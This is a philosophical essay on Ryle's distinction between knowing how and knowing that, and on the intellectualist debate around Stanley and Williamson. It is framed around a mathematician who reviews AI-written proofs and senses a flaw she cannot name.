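# Knowing how, knowing that, and intuitive oversight of AI reasoning

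## Knowing how, knowing that, and the overseer who cannot say what is wrong

Philosophers usually distinguish knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. Since the 1940s they have argued over how deep the difference goes. Some think that knowing how to do something is ultimately knowing a fact about a way of doing it. Others think that no collection of facts could amount to knowing how. The dispute is about intelligence and action in general, but it also bears on experts who can judge more than they can explain, as people who check the reasoning of AI systems sometimes do.

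Ana is a mathematician who reviews machine-written proofs. She has read one proof, about a dozen pages long, twice, and each line seems to follow from the lines before it. She has found no counterexample and no lemma she would call false, but she is sure that something is wrong. When a colleague who wants to build on the result asks what the problem is, she admits that she cannot point to a line and knows only that she would not trust the proof.

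As an overseer, Ana has to check an AI system's reasoning and accept it, reject it or send it for further checking. Her colleague finds it hard to decide what to do with her answer. He would waste a week rechecking the proof if he heeded her and it was sound, but if he ignored her and she was right, everything he built on the theorem would rely on a flawed proof.

One argument for heeding Ana starts from her skill. She is good at her job, so she knows how to spot flawed reasoning. Quite a few philosophers now hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. It seems to follow that when Ana senses a flaw, she *knows* that something is wrong, and that her colleague should treat her as someone who knows but cannot explain. Several terms in this argument need defining before anyone can judge it.

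### Two kinds of knowledge, and two views of how they are related

A proposition is what a that-clause states, such as that Ithaca is in New York State or that this proof is flawed, and it is either true or false. Knowing that, or propositional knowledge, is knowing that a proposition is true, which requires more than a true belief. Suppose Ana rejects a proof because she misreads a symbol on page three, and the proof happens to contain a real error on page nine. Her belief that the proof is flawed is true only by luck, so most philosophers would deny that she knows it. If the proof were sound, she could not know that it was flawed, however strongly she believed it.

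We ascribe knowing how when we say that someone knows how to do something, such as make a pie or swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* adds acquaintance, the knowledge we have of our mothers and friends, to the usual kinds of knowledge, but acquaintance plays only a small part in the dispute.

Intellectualism is the view that knowing how is a kind of propositional knowledge. Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II* sets out a version in which a woman knows how to swim when she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. One way is enough, just as a cook with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. These intellectualists add that she must think of the way "under a practical mode of presentation", a manner of thinking that is supposed to distinguish the swimmer from a spectator who has had the same way pointed out to him.

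Anti-intellectualism is the view that knowing how is not a kind of propositional knowledge, usually because its defenders take knowing how to be an ability or a complex of dispositions. Someone who knows how to cook an omelette may also be able to recite many facts about eggs and pans. On the anti-intellectualist view, her knowing how consists in being able to cook the omelette well, not in knowing those facts. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) uses omelettes as an example in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, along with designing dresses and persuading juries.

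On Ryle's account, Ana's work can be a case of knowing how even though it consists entirely of thinking. He argued that a person shows knowledge of a principle of inference by drawing valid inferences and by avoiding, detecting and correcting fallacies, and that reciting the logician's formula is neither necessary nor enough. A sharp pupil may argue well without ever having heard of formal logic. Spotting bad arguments was among the cases for which Ryle drew his distinction, so applying it to Ana doesn't require extending a theory of physical skills such as swimming.

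Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, shows that "intellectualism" and "anti-intellectualism" were already in wide use when Ryle wrote, as part of a long dispute about human motivation in philosophy, psychology, economics and political science. Kremer argues that Ryle would have rejected the label "anti-intellectualist", which is still applied to him, because he wanted a position between the two camps. *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers* describes an unrelated view that is also called "intellectualism", or "purism". On this view, whether someone knows something depends only on factors bearing on truth, such as evidence and reliability, and not on practical stakes.

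Ryle gave his paper as the presidential address to the Aristotelian Society on 5 November 1945. It appeared in the society's *Proceedings* the following year, and he returned to the subject in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He complained that philosophers either ignored the discovery of ways of doing things or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts, and he argued that the reduction leads to an infinite regress. His distinction was the standard view for decades, and psychologists and neuroscientists used it to describe their own findings. Some objections appeared in journals, but Kent Bach, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suspects that most philosophers who accepted the distinction gave little thought to what knowing how is, and that many confused it with being able to do the thing. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of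 knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits their article with starting the contemporary debate, and notes that critics contested both its method and its reading of Ryle. New theories followed on both sides, and the dispute remains unresolved.

### What "she can tell" runs together

When Ana's colleague says to someone else, "She can tell when a proof is bad", he may mean several things. Some of the tempting argument's appeal comes from leaving this ambiguity unresolved.

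He may be talking about her skill, her lasting ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Ana has this ability even when she is asleep. It is a matter of how she does over many proofs, so a single morning's work can't establish or refute that she has it.

He may instead mean that she has a method and knows something about it. Perhaps she knows that she slows down wherever an author writes "clearly", or that she tries each lemma on a small case, or perhaps she knows much less. A person can certainly have a skill without a correct account of their method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ball players who, when catching, flick their gaze ahead of the ball at least once during its flight, yet wrongly believe that they track it the whole time. (Intellectualists reply that a player can hold a false belief about their method alongside a true one, which shows in how they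 act.) Ryle describes the opposite case, a pupil who knows many logical formulae by heart but is no good at arguing.

Or the colleague may mean her verdict, which is her judgement that something is wrong with this particular proof. Even highly skilled reviewers sometimes reach wrong verdicts, and a novice who rejects every proof will be right about some of them.

Ana cannot put the grounds of her verdict into words, which is different from being unable to describe her method. She might be able to explain how she reads proofs and still be unable to say what is wrong with this one. She might also be able to circle the faulty line every time without knowing what drew her attention to it.

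Writers disagree about how skill is related to knowing how. Ryle used the two expressions interchangeably. Ordinary speech sometimes separates them, as when we say that John knows how to make risotto but is hardly skilled at it. In a 2017 paper, Stanley and Williamson themselves described skills as dispositions to know, rather than as standing states of propositional knowledge. Pavese treats it as a separate question whether a theory of knowing how and the matching theory of skill must be true or false together. Saying that Ana has skill, in the sense of a capacity to sort good proofs from bad, therefore leaves open whether she knows how to sort them.

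### The inference, step by step

With these distinctions in hand, the argument for heeding Ana runs as follows.

1. Ana knows how to spot flawed reasoning.
2. Knowing how is a kind of knowing that.
3. So when she senses a flaw, she knows that something is wrong.

Ana's colleague could support the opening premise with her record of how many flawed proofs she flagged and how many sound ones she flagged along with them. That record is evidence of ability, but nearly everyone in the debate agrees that ability is not enough for knowing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he cannot stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, yet it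 seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him. A natural explanation is that she cannot do it intentionally.

Ana could be like Susie. Suppose the system she reviews tends to be long-winded when it goes wrong, and this is what unsettles her, although she believes she is responding to the mathematics. Her record would be excellent until the developer trained the system to write more tersely. A colleague deciding whether to heed her has good reason to care about this, because her past successes are a guide to the present proof only if whatever produced them still holds. There is also some doubt whether Ana senses flaws intentionally, since she reads the proof on purpose but doesn't choose to feel uneasy.

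The claim that knowing how is a kind of knowing that is the one on which philosophers have spent most of their effort. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied to Stanley and Williamson that they had given no reason to take the proposal seriously. Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, holds that the two are distinct but that neither concept is intelligible without the other. He is arguing against Stanley and also against Stephen Hetherington, who runs the reduction in the other direction and takes knowing that to be a kind of ability, which includes being able to assert the fact, to justify it and to answer questions about it. (On Hetherington's view Ana, who can assert that the proof is flawed but cannot justify it, has part of the relevant ability and lacks another part.)

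Even some self-described intellectualists reject this premise. Bengson and Moffett (2011) define intellectualism more broadly than Stanley and Williamson do. On their definition, knowing how must be grounded at least partly in attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, but it need not be knowledge of any fact. In their own view, knowing how to do something is understanding a way of doing it, much as one may know a city or a person. A revival of intellectualism therefore would not by itself show that the second premise is true.

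If the premise is false, the argument doesn't let him infer from Ana's competence alone that she knows any fact. He still couldn't conclude that she knows nothing, since she might know in some other way that the proof is flawed. If the premise is true, Ana knows at least one fact because she is good at this, and he can fairly ask what people ask about any claim to know a fact: what supports it, whether contrary evidence could undermine it, and whether she could pass it on by telling him.

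The remaining dispute is whether the conclusion follows. On Stanley and Williamson's account, if Ana knows how to spot flawed reasoning, she knows that a certain way of spotting it is one she could use. The conclusion is about different knowledge, that the dozen-page proof on her desk is flawed. A person can know that a test detects a disease without knowing whether the patient in front of her has it, and the first two premises don't settle whether anything in Ana's case takes her from the first kind of knowledge to the second. The answer affects what her colleague does next. If Ana knows that the proof is flawed, then it is flawed, and he can send it back today. If she has only an educated suspicion, he has to ask how often her suspicions are right and what he would lose if the checking took another week.

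## Ryle's arguments that knowing how is not knowledge of facts

The argument for heeding Ana relies on the premise that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, which Ryle tried to disprove. He claimed in 1945 that nobody can define knowing how in terms of knowing that, and that knowing how is the more basic of the two. Philosophers still discuss four of his arguments. One of them is closest to Ana's work because it is about reasoning.

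### A thought before every act

According to the doctrine that Ryle called "the intellectualist legend", people act intelligently only when they first consider a suitable proposition and then act on it. A chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking, and Ana would have to run through the rules of inference before judging a line. But people can also consider a proposition well or badly. If they must consider it well, the doctrine requires them to consider another proposition first, and another before that, without end. Ryle (1949) called this the crucial objection in *The Concept of Mind*. In his earlier paper he compared the problem to borrowing money, which nobody could do if nobody had any.

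Later writers recast the objection as an argument about knowledge. They disagree about how best to do so, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with these premises:

1. Whenever someone does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition.
3. To use her knowledge of a proposition, she must contemplate the proposition.

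Suppose Ana checks a lemma. By the first premise, she uses her knowledge of how to check lemmas. By the second, this is knowledge of a proposition, so by the third, she must contemplate that proposition. Contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate the proposition. That is knowledge of another proposition, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end, so she never gets to check the lemma. But people do check lemmas, so at least one premise is false. Ryle's followers conclude that it is the second, intellectualism.

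In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet rejected the third premise instead. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes his example. Ginet knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing. He uses this knowledge whenever he leaves the room, "quite automatically", without putting that proposition or any other into words. Ana likewise doesn't stop to tell herself that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum when she relies on that fact. If people can act on factual knowledge without contemplating it, the regress doesn't start.

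Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, offers an explanation of why Ryle missed this simple reply. He argues that in 1945 Ryle still shared the view of the older Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson that knowing a fact is a capacity exercised by apprehending that fact in thought. On that view, intelligent swimming or joking has to draw on something other than factual knowledge. By 1949 Ryle was describing knowledge and belief as dispositions that show themselves in many ways. He imagines a skater who keeps saying that the ice will hold, but who shows his doubts by staying near the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle. The view that beliefs show in conduct like this is already close to Ginet's view of the door.

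Stanley and Williamson also narrowed the first premise to intentional actions, the only ones for which it is plausible. A clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy man who trips by accident doesn't. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light may have in mind the proposition that the light is red without having set out to contemplate it. According to the encyclopedia, Noë suggested that such contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. *Regarding a Regress* (Cath 2013) defends Stanley and Williamson against Noë's criticisms, and it is hard to see why every use of knowledge would involve an intentional act of this kind.

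### Regresses that do without contemplation

Even if people can use a fact without contemplating it, using a fact seems to take more than having it. Ryle's example is a man who can recite a list of road distances, including the distance from Oxford to Henley. When someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says the man possesses the fact as a museum possesses an exhibit, but to use it he would need to possess it as a workshop possesses a tool.

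Cath builds a new regress from this thought, the employment regress. He replaces the premise about contemplation with the premise that whoever uses her knowledge of a fact also uses her knowledge of how to use it, and that these are two different states. When Ginet leaves the room, he uses his knowledge that the knob opens the door, so he also uses his knowledge of how to apply that knowledge. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of a second fact. He must also know how to apply the second fact, which means knowing a third, and so on. Cath considers this the most basic and plausible form of the regress against intellectualism, but he still thinks it fails.

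One reply is that using knowledge is often more like a reflex than an action. Ginet intends to open the door, but he doesn't also intend to apply what he knows about doors. Intellectualists add that the new premise treats factual knowledge as inert until someone retrieves it. They also argue that if using factual knowledge is an act that requires further know-how, then using know-how should be one too, so Ryle's own account leads to a regress.

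Ryle's answer to the last point is that someone who acts skilfully does one thing in a certain manner, much as a dancer who dances gracefully makes no extra movements. On this view, exercising a skill isn't a second act, so it needs no further skill. But intellectualists can likewise hold that acting on a fact is a single act, and then the employment regress can't start against either view.

In 2017 Brian Weatherson tried to revive the regress for performances that are intelligent without being intentional. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing does so intelligently, though she doesn't decide to remember. Weatherson assumes that anyone who performs intelligently manifests her knowledge of how to do so, whether or not she acts intentionally. The driver knows thousands of facts, and the one about blind spots came to her when she needed it. If remembering it then was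 an intelligent performance, it manifested some knowing how. According to the intellectualist, this is knowledge of a further fact, which she must also have drawn on at the right time.

This version directly affects the argument for heeding Ana, because she doesn't choose to feel uneasy. If intellectualists stop the earlier regresses by saying that only intentional actions use knowing how, they must also say that Ana's unease doesn't use hers. Her skill would then no longer support her verdict in the way the argument requires. To keep that support, they must accept that unintentional performances can use knowing how, and so must respond to Weatherson.

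The encyclopedia suggests doing this by separating two senses of "manifest". In one sense, an action manifests knowledge when the knowledge guides it. In the other, the action only has to be evidence of the knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The driver's timely memory could then be evidence that she knows how to reverse, even if no further knowledge guided it. This stops the regress but doesn't explain why the right fact came to her.

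Small thinks Ryle was pointing to this gap all along. Stanley's later version of intellectualism, which he calls "reasonable", drops the prior act of recitation and holds only that propositional knowledge guides intelligent action. Small replies with a longer story about a door. A woman may know that she can open it by turning the knob, kicking it near the knob, pressing a button or ordering a subordinate to do it. She could open the door in any of these ways, so her knowledge of these facts doesn't explain why choosing one was clever and choosing another would have been stupid. Even if she sensibly chooses the knob, she may twist it so hard that she rips it off.

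An intellectualist could describe the ways more finely, counting "turning the knob gently" and "turning it violently" as different ways. Small says the agent then has more ways to choose from, and her choice needs more explaining. If the intellectualist describes the ways more coarsely, how she carries out her choice needs explaining instead. *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) similarly concludes that however Stanley individuates the propositions, his way of stopping the regress cannot yield an adequate account of skilful action.

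Stanley holds that automatic mechanisms apply a person's knowledge. Small objects that what a mechanism does inside someone may not be something she does herself, and borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a man's pupils widen in the dark but *he* doesn't widen them. Stanley counters that Ryle's dispositions offer nothing better than mechanical guidance. Ryle would point to his mountaineer, who crosses icy rocks in the dark by testing his footing, adjusting to what he finds, and learning as he goes. The example describes the difference between skill and habit well, but it doesn't explain what produces that difference. I therefore think Small's objection is a fair demand for an explanation, but weaker than the contradiction that the original regress argument was meant to establish.

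### The player who memorises every maxim

Ryle's other well-known argument does not rely on a regress. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent accepts them all and learns them by heart, but still plays stupidly. Ryle reasons that if knowing how to play well consisted in knowing facts, learning some set of facts would be enough to make a stupid player clever. He thinks it obvious that no such set exists.

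Reviewers of proofs could run the same experiment. Ana might give a new colleague a list of all the kinds of error she has missed: a division by a quantity that may be zero, a limit and an integral exchanged without justification, a lemma that assumes what it is meant to prove. He could know the whole list and still miss a division by zero when he reads a proof.

Ryle expected intellectualists to answer that the stupid player didn't "really" know the maxims, since he had only learned to repeat them. They might also suggest that he would play well if he thought of the right maxim when he needed it. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to do this, and that even if he happened to, he might not see that the maxim was the right one or how to apply it.

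Ryle also rejected a more careful proposal, that what a skilled person knows is a set of generalisations of the form "whenever someone does this in such a situation, that tends to happen". A man could know plenty of these about cooking, and even teach them well, and still be a bad cook, while a girl with a flair for cooking might never have considered one. Drawing sound generalisations from experience is also a skill, and people must have had that skill before they could learn any generalisation about how to generalise.

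The chess example has a gap, however, because the clever player tells the stupid player everything he can think of, which may be less than everything he knows. At most the example shows that nobody becomes a good player merely by learning facts that someone else can state to him. Modern intellectualists can accept that, because on their view the skilled player thinks of a way of playing in a practical manner, while the stupid player has only heard it described. Ryle's objection then depends on whether anyone can explain this practical manner of thinking without presupposing the skill it is meant to explain.

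The same proposal helps with a smaller complaint of Ryle's. He pointed out that maxims and recipes are most naturally expressed as instructions, and nobody can affirm or deny an instruction such as "check the denominator". Modern intellectualists have in mind propositions like "this is a way for me to check a proof", which can be true or false.

### The pupil who cannot see that the conclusion follows

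In 1895, the logician Lewis Carroll published a puzzle about a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Ryle adapted the puzzle, replacing the tortoise with a pupil. Suppose the pupil accepts that a certain number is divisible by four, and that if it is divisible by four, it is even. He understands the claim that the number is even but doesn't see that it follows from the premises.

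Call the two premises A and B, and the conclusion Z. The teacher supposes that the pupil has overlooked something and gives him another proposition:

- C: if A and B are true, then Z is true.

The pupil understands C and dutifully writes it down under A and B. He still doesn't see that Z follows. So the teacher adds another:

- D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true.

The pupil accepts D too, but this doesn't help, and the teacher can keep adding propositions indefinitely. Each is true and the pupil believes it, but it becomes one more premise from which the pupil fails to draw the conclusion.

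Ryle thought the teacher was wrong about what the pupil lacked. The teacher assumed that knowing how to reason consists in knowing the premises, the conclusion and some propositions that connect them. The pupil knows all of these but can't move from accepting some of them to accepting another. Ryle allowed that a good reasoner knows rules of inference, but he held that knowing such a rule is being able to do something, so he counted detecting fallacies as a way of showing that one knows it.

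Ana's job is to detect fallacies, so if Ryle is right about the pupil, he is also right about what makes her good at her job. Imagine a reviewer who has the opposite problem from the pupil and accepts conclusions that don't follow. For each faulty step, a colleague could tell him, correctly, that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. He might accept each of these facts and still approve the next proof with the same mistake, in which case he would have learned more about bad proofs without getting better at finding them.

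In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle compares detecting fallacies to the skill of a wit, who can spot a bad joke without having a recipe for good ones. He also thought that judging a performance draws on the same knowledge as giving one. A critic of experimental technique must know how to experiment, although she need not be as good at it as the people she criticises. On this account, Ana knows how to spot a bad proof partly because she knows how to prove things. She need not be able to teach this skill. Similarly, Ryle's sailor boy can tell whether someone is tying a knot correctly but probably couldn't describe in words how to tie it.

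The most direct reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Stanley, is that the pupil doesn't understand the premises. B says that *if* the number is divisible by four, it is even. According to inferentialism, understanding "if" partly consists in being disposed to accept the second half of such a sentence after accepting the whole sentence and its first half. The pupil has no such disposition, so he doesn't understand B and therefore doesn't know that it is true. He is then no longer an example of someone who knows all the relevant facts and still cannot reason.

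This is partly right. If a pupil granted A and B but did not accept Z, we would begin to wonder what he meant by "if". But inferentialism is controversial, and one of its prominent critics is Williamson, Stanley's co-author on the paper that revived intellectualism. A logician might come to doubt that the inference is valid for certain complicated conditionals and refuse to draw it in those cases, but she would still understand the word "if".

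The intellectualist who gives this reply may also concede too much to Ryle. The reply makes a readiness to infer part of grasping a proposition, and Ryle thought that people need to know how to do certain things before they can know any facts. He could welcome the suggestion that nobody knows B without knowing how to reason from it. The intellectualist would have to answer that the pupil lacks only a disposition, and not any knowing how. Both sides agree that a disposition to succeed isn't enough for knowing how, so the intellectualist can give this answer, but would still need to defend it.

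My main doubt is whether the reply extends far beyond the case it handles best, a pupil who fails at the simplest possible inference. Ana differs from weaker reviewers on much harder material. Suppose a proof establishes that for every point there is a bound, and four pages later it uses a single bound for all the points. A weaker reviewer may understand "every" and "there is" well enough to explain the difference between the two claims and give an example in which the first is true and the second false. He still misses the slip that Ana catches. It would be strange to say that he fails to understand the premises. Ryle was interested in what this reviewer lacks, and a theory of the meaning of "if" doesn't supply it.

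Intellectualists could also reply that the pupil knows the rule but doesn't think of it practically, as they said of the chess player. Or they could reply that he cannot grant that the rule applies to the case in front of him. But the teacher could tell him that it applies, and he could add this to his list with the same result as before. So the intellectualist must say that something other than a missing statement keeps him from granting it, which leads back to the practical manner of thinking.

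Ryle's 1945 paper briefly describes someone in Ana's position. A conscientious man doesn't know what to do in an unusual situation and tries to argue himself into a course of action. Ryle says the man might have a correct "hunch" that his arguments were invalid, though he could find no fallacy in them. So Ryle thought a person could sense that an argument was bad without being able to locate the fault. The passage doesn't show that he would have called this knowledge, because a hunch can be correct by luck.

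### Knowing how in part, or better than someone else

Ryle argued that knowing how cannot be a kind of knowledge of facts, because it comes in degrees and knowing a fact does not. A chess player may know the game fairly well, and a champion knows it better but still has much to learn. But it seems that a boy either knows that Sussex is an English county or doesn't, and it would be odd to say that he partly knows it or that his sister knows it better. According to the encyclopedia, Kremer finds two points in this argument. The first is that we use words like "partly" and "better" with "knows how" but not with "knows that". The second is that people improve gradually at a skill but learn a fact more or less at once. Bengson and Moffett also rely on degrees when they liken knowing how to knowing a person or a city.

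Pavese replies that knowing who came to a party or where it was also comes in degrees, though it seems to consist entirely in knowing facts. If Ana knows that two of her colleagues came but has no idea about the rest, she knows in part who came, because she knows some of the facts that make up the full answer. If one guest can say only that the party was in Turin and another can give the street and number, the second knows better where it was, because that guest knows a fact that answers the question better. Knowing how to play chess could come in degrees for the same reasons, if it consists in knowing an answer to the question of how to play.

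Ryle had left room for this reply. He allowed that a boy can have partial knowledge of the counties of England by knowing some and not others, but he set this aside as a special case of knowing part of a body of truths. Pavese proposes that knowing how can be partial in the same way. I think this answers the point about language, because the words "partly" and "better" no longer show that knowing how involves something other than factual knowledge.

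The point about learning is harder to answer in this way. Suppose Ana finds the same kinds of error as she did ten years ago, but faster and with fewer false alarms. It isn't obvious that she has learned more of the answer to how one spots a flaw. Ryle mentions that an ordinary player never reads a champion's moves as quickly or as surely as the champion makes them, and quickness doesn't look like a piece of information. Pavese would say that Ana has mastered a practical way of representing the task, which takes time and practice. That may be so, but this answer relies on the same notion that intellectualists need for the chess player and the pupil.

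Whatever explains the degrees, Ana's colleague has to apply them to her skill. She may be much better at checking algebra than probability, and he can reasonably give her more weight on algebra, but this particular proof is either flawed or not. Ryle observes that we can ask what grounds someone has for accepting a proposition but cannot ask this about his skill at cards. When the colleague asks Ana for her grounds, he is asking about her verdict on the proof.

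### What Ryle meant to refute

Small quotes both Cath and Stanley as saying that Ryle's regress attacks a view about what makes an action intelligent, and that Ryle hoped to draw his conclusion about knowing how from the failure of that view. They think the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can say that knowing how is knowledge of facts without adding that people must consider those facts before they act.

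Small accepts their description of the target but denies that Ryle was working toward something else. He reads the chapter on knowing how in *The Concept of Mind* together with the chapters that follow it, on the will and on motives. He argues that in each chapter Ryle rejects the idea that a hidden mental cause turns a mere bodily movement into an intelligent, voluntary or motivated action. If that was Ryle's concern, he would have objected as much to a hidden state of knowing how that controlled the body as to hidden knowledge of a fact. Small concludes, as Kremer does, that Ryle's position was between intellectualism and the view that skill is a bare disposition of the kind a machine might have.

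Julia Tanney goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, published in 2026. She says that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms to attack the idea that intelligence requires apprehending truths, not as names for two kinds of knowledge. In ordinary English the phrases are often interchangeable. Tanney's puppy has learned to sit on command, and we may say that he knows how to sit when she tells him to or that he knows that he should. Nobody thinks that the dog has two kinds of knowledge or has grasped a proposition.

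Tanney also thinks that the regress still threatens modern intellectualists, who say that a skilled person entertains a proposition under a particular mode of presentation. She asks whether the person entertains it under the correct mode, since this too could be done well or badly. If the intellectualist answers that it simply happens correctly, she doubts that the proposition explains anything. The intellectualist can reply that every explanation of a skill has to end somewhere, and that it may as well end with a mechanism that works. Small and Stanley disagree about the same point.

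*Two Conceptions of Mind and Action* also takes Ryle to have started from qualities of intellect and character in general, so there is fairly wide agreement that he was concerned with more than knowing how. But readers who say that he made no claim about kinds of knowledge must explain why he wrote in 1945 that he wanted "to prove that knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that". He may have cared more about intelligence, and he may have meant something narrower by "knowledge-that" than philosophers mean now, but he did assert what Stanley and Williamson later denied.

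Ryle's arguments succeed against the intellectualist legend. Stanley himself concedes that a theory on which people must recite propositions before acting intelligently runs into a vicious regress. Cath and Stanley deny that the arguments also refute intellectualists who don't require this recitation, while Noë thinks a regress argument close to Ryle's own succeeds. The examples of the chess player and the pupil also raise difficulties for these intellectualists, but how serious they are depends on what a practical way of thinking turns out to be. Even before that is settled, it would be a mistake for Ana's colleague to discount her verdict on the ground that no rule of inference went through her mind as she read, since none need do so when she reads a sound proof and rightly accepts it.

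## The argument from language and action that knowing how is knowledge of facts

Even if all of Ryle's arguments failed, knowing how might still not be knowledge of facts, so intellectualists need a positive argument for their view. The argument that revived it came from the grammar of English. In 1998 Jason Stanley was writing a paper on what it is to know the meaning of a word. Michael Devitt had argued that this is knowing how, not factual knowledge. Stanley answered in a footnote that, on every theory linguists then had of sentences like "she knows where to go", knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. He sent the paper to Timothy Williamson, who already held a similar view, and they began work on their joint article. Stanley (2011) tells this story in *Know How*, where his thesis is that when you learned how to swim, you learned some facts about swimming.

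Pavese thinks the best case for intellectualism comes from action rather than grammar, and in particular from what people must know to do something intentionally.

### From a question to a fact

The linguistic argument has three steps.

1. "Ana knows how to spot flawed reasoning" has a question inside it, just as "Ana knows where to find the key" does.
2. To know where to find the key is to know a proposition that answers the question, such as that the key is in the top drawer. Other questions that follow "knows" work in the same way.
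3. So to know how to spot flawed reasoning is to know a proposition that answers the question of how to spot it.

The first step compares "knowing how to" with similar phrases. Paul Snowdon (2003) pointed out in *Knowing How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered* that we also speak of knowing where to put an object, when to bow in a ceremony, whether to water a plant and who to ask for a key. These don't seem to be abilities. A man may know where to put a box but be too short to reach the shelf, and a courtier who can't bow because of a back injury may still know when to bow. "How" without "to" fits the pattern too, since knowing how Hillary prepared for Everest is knowing some fact about his preparations. A follower of Ryle must therefore treat "how to" as the one exception, which isn't absurd but needs a reason.

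Most linguists accept some version of the second step. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, trace the version Stanley and Williamson used to the linguist Lauri Karttunen, who published it in 1977. Snowdon explains that sentences such as "Ana knows who refereed the paper" are useful because they let us report knowledge we don't have ourselves. Ana's colleague can sensibly add "but I don't" to that sentence, but he can't sensibly add it to "Ana knows that Baker refereed the paper."

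Some philosophers doubt that the words after "knows" stand for a question. If "who left yesterday" stood for a question, it should be interchangeable with "the question of who left yesterday". But Jenny may discover an interesting question, namely who left yesterday, without discovering who left. Stanley replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that "discover" and "know" each have two meanings. People can be acquainted with a thing, including a question, or they can know the answer to a question, and German has separate verbs for these, *kennen* and *wissen*. The reply is convincing, since Ana may be familiar for years with the question of whether a conjecture is true before she knows whether it is.

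### Which question, and how much of the answer

The phrase "how to spot flawed reasoning" doesn't specify who does the spotting. Kent Bach's review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two examples. If Karl knows how to apply for a passport, he probably knows how anyone would apply for one, but if he knows how to curl his tongue, he knows how to curl his own.

For skills, intellectualists choose the reading about oneself. A ski instructor who has never managed a certain jump may know how one does it, but it is doubtful that she knows how to do it herself. Noë agrees that knowing how something is done is knowledge of facts, but denies that this is the same as knowing how to do it. His dispute with Stanley and Williamson therefore concerns the reading about oneself.

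The phrase is also ambiguous between how one *could* do something and how one *should* do it. Someone who knows how to speak to a police officer knows that one should speak politely. When we say that Ana knows how to spot flawed reasoning, we usually mean that she knows how she could spot it, not how she should.

Ana doesn't need to know a complete answer, which would list every way she could spot a flaw, including ways that nobody has thought of. One way is enough, but not every way counts. Snowdon imagines a quiz in which contestants must give the month of each historical event. A contestant who can say only that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 has a true answer to the question of when it happened, but that answer doesn't count in the quiz. Similarly, Ana knows that she could find flaws by sending each proof to three specialists, but her colleague doesn't have this in mind when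 he praises her eye for flaws.

With these choices made, the intellectualist's condition is:

> S knows how to do X if and only if, for some way *w*, S knows that *w* is a way for S to do X.

The position of "for some way" matters. A child who sees all her classmates riding bicycles may know that there is some way for her to ride one too, but she doesn't yet know how to ride. For that, there must be a particular way that she knows is a way for her to ride. In symbols, if K stands for "S knows that" and ∃*w* for "there is a way *w* such that", the condition is ∃*w* K(*w* is a way for S to do X), and the child satisfies only K ∃*w*(*w* is a way for S to do X). Stanley and Williamson also require that S think of the way practically.

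### The fact that intellectualists credit to Ana

Suppose Ana reads a proof by asking when each step could fail and testing any lemma she doubts on a small case. If this is the relevant way, the fact she knows is that reading like this is a way for her to spot flawed reasoning. This fact is about Ana, a way of reading, and the activity of spotting flawed reasoning, not about the dozen-page proof on her desk. She knew it last year, before the AI system wrote the proof, and she would still know it if the proof turned out to be sound.

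Stanley insists that a theory of knowing how should be part of a general theory of knowing the answers to questions. A fielder may know how to catch a ball, when to catch it and where to put his glove, and the theory should cover all three. Applied to Ana, it gives different facts for different questions:

| What someone might say about Ana | What she must know for it to be true |
|---|---|
| She knows how to spot flawed reasoning. | Of some way, that it is a way for her to spot flawed reasoning |
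| She knows whether this proof is flawed. | That it is flawed, or that it isn't |
| She knows where this proof goes wrong. | Of some place in the proof, that it goes wrong there |

The theory of questions provides no way to get from one of these facts to another, just as a fielder can't learn that someone has just hit a ball merely from knowing how to catch one.

The connection is even looser than it looks, because knowing one way to spot flaws is enough to count as knowing how. Ana may know how to spot flaws by trying lemmas on small cases, but her unease about this proof may have come from something else, such as its tone. The sentence "she knows how to spot flawed reasoning" would still be true, but the method that makes it true would have played no part in her verdict.

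### "How to" as the name of a way

Bengson and Moffett, who think that knowing how to do something is understanding a way to do it rather than knowing a fact, also appeal to grammar. They note that "she knows how to swim" and "she knows a way to swim" seem interchangeable almost everywhere. If so, "how to swim" may name a way, as "Paris" names a city.

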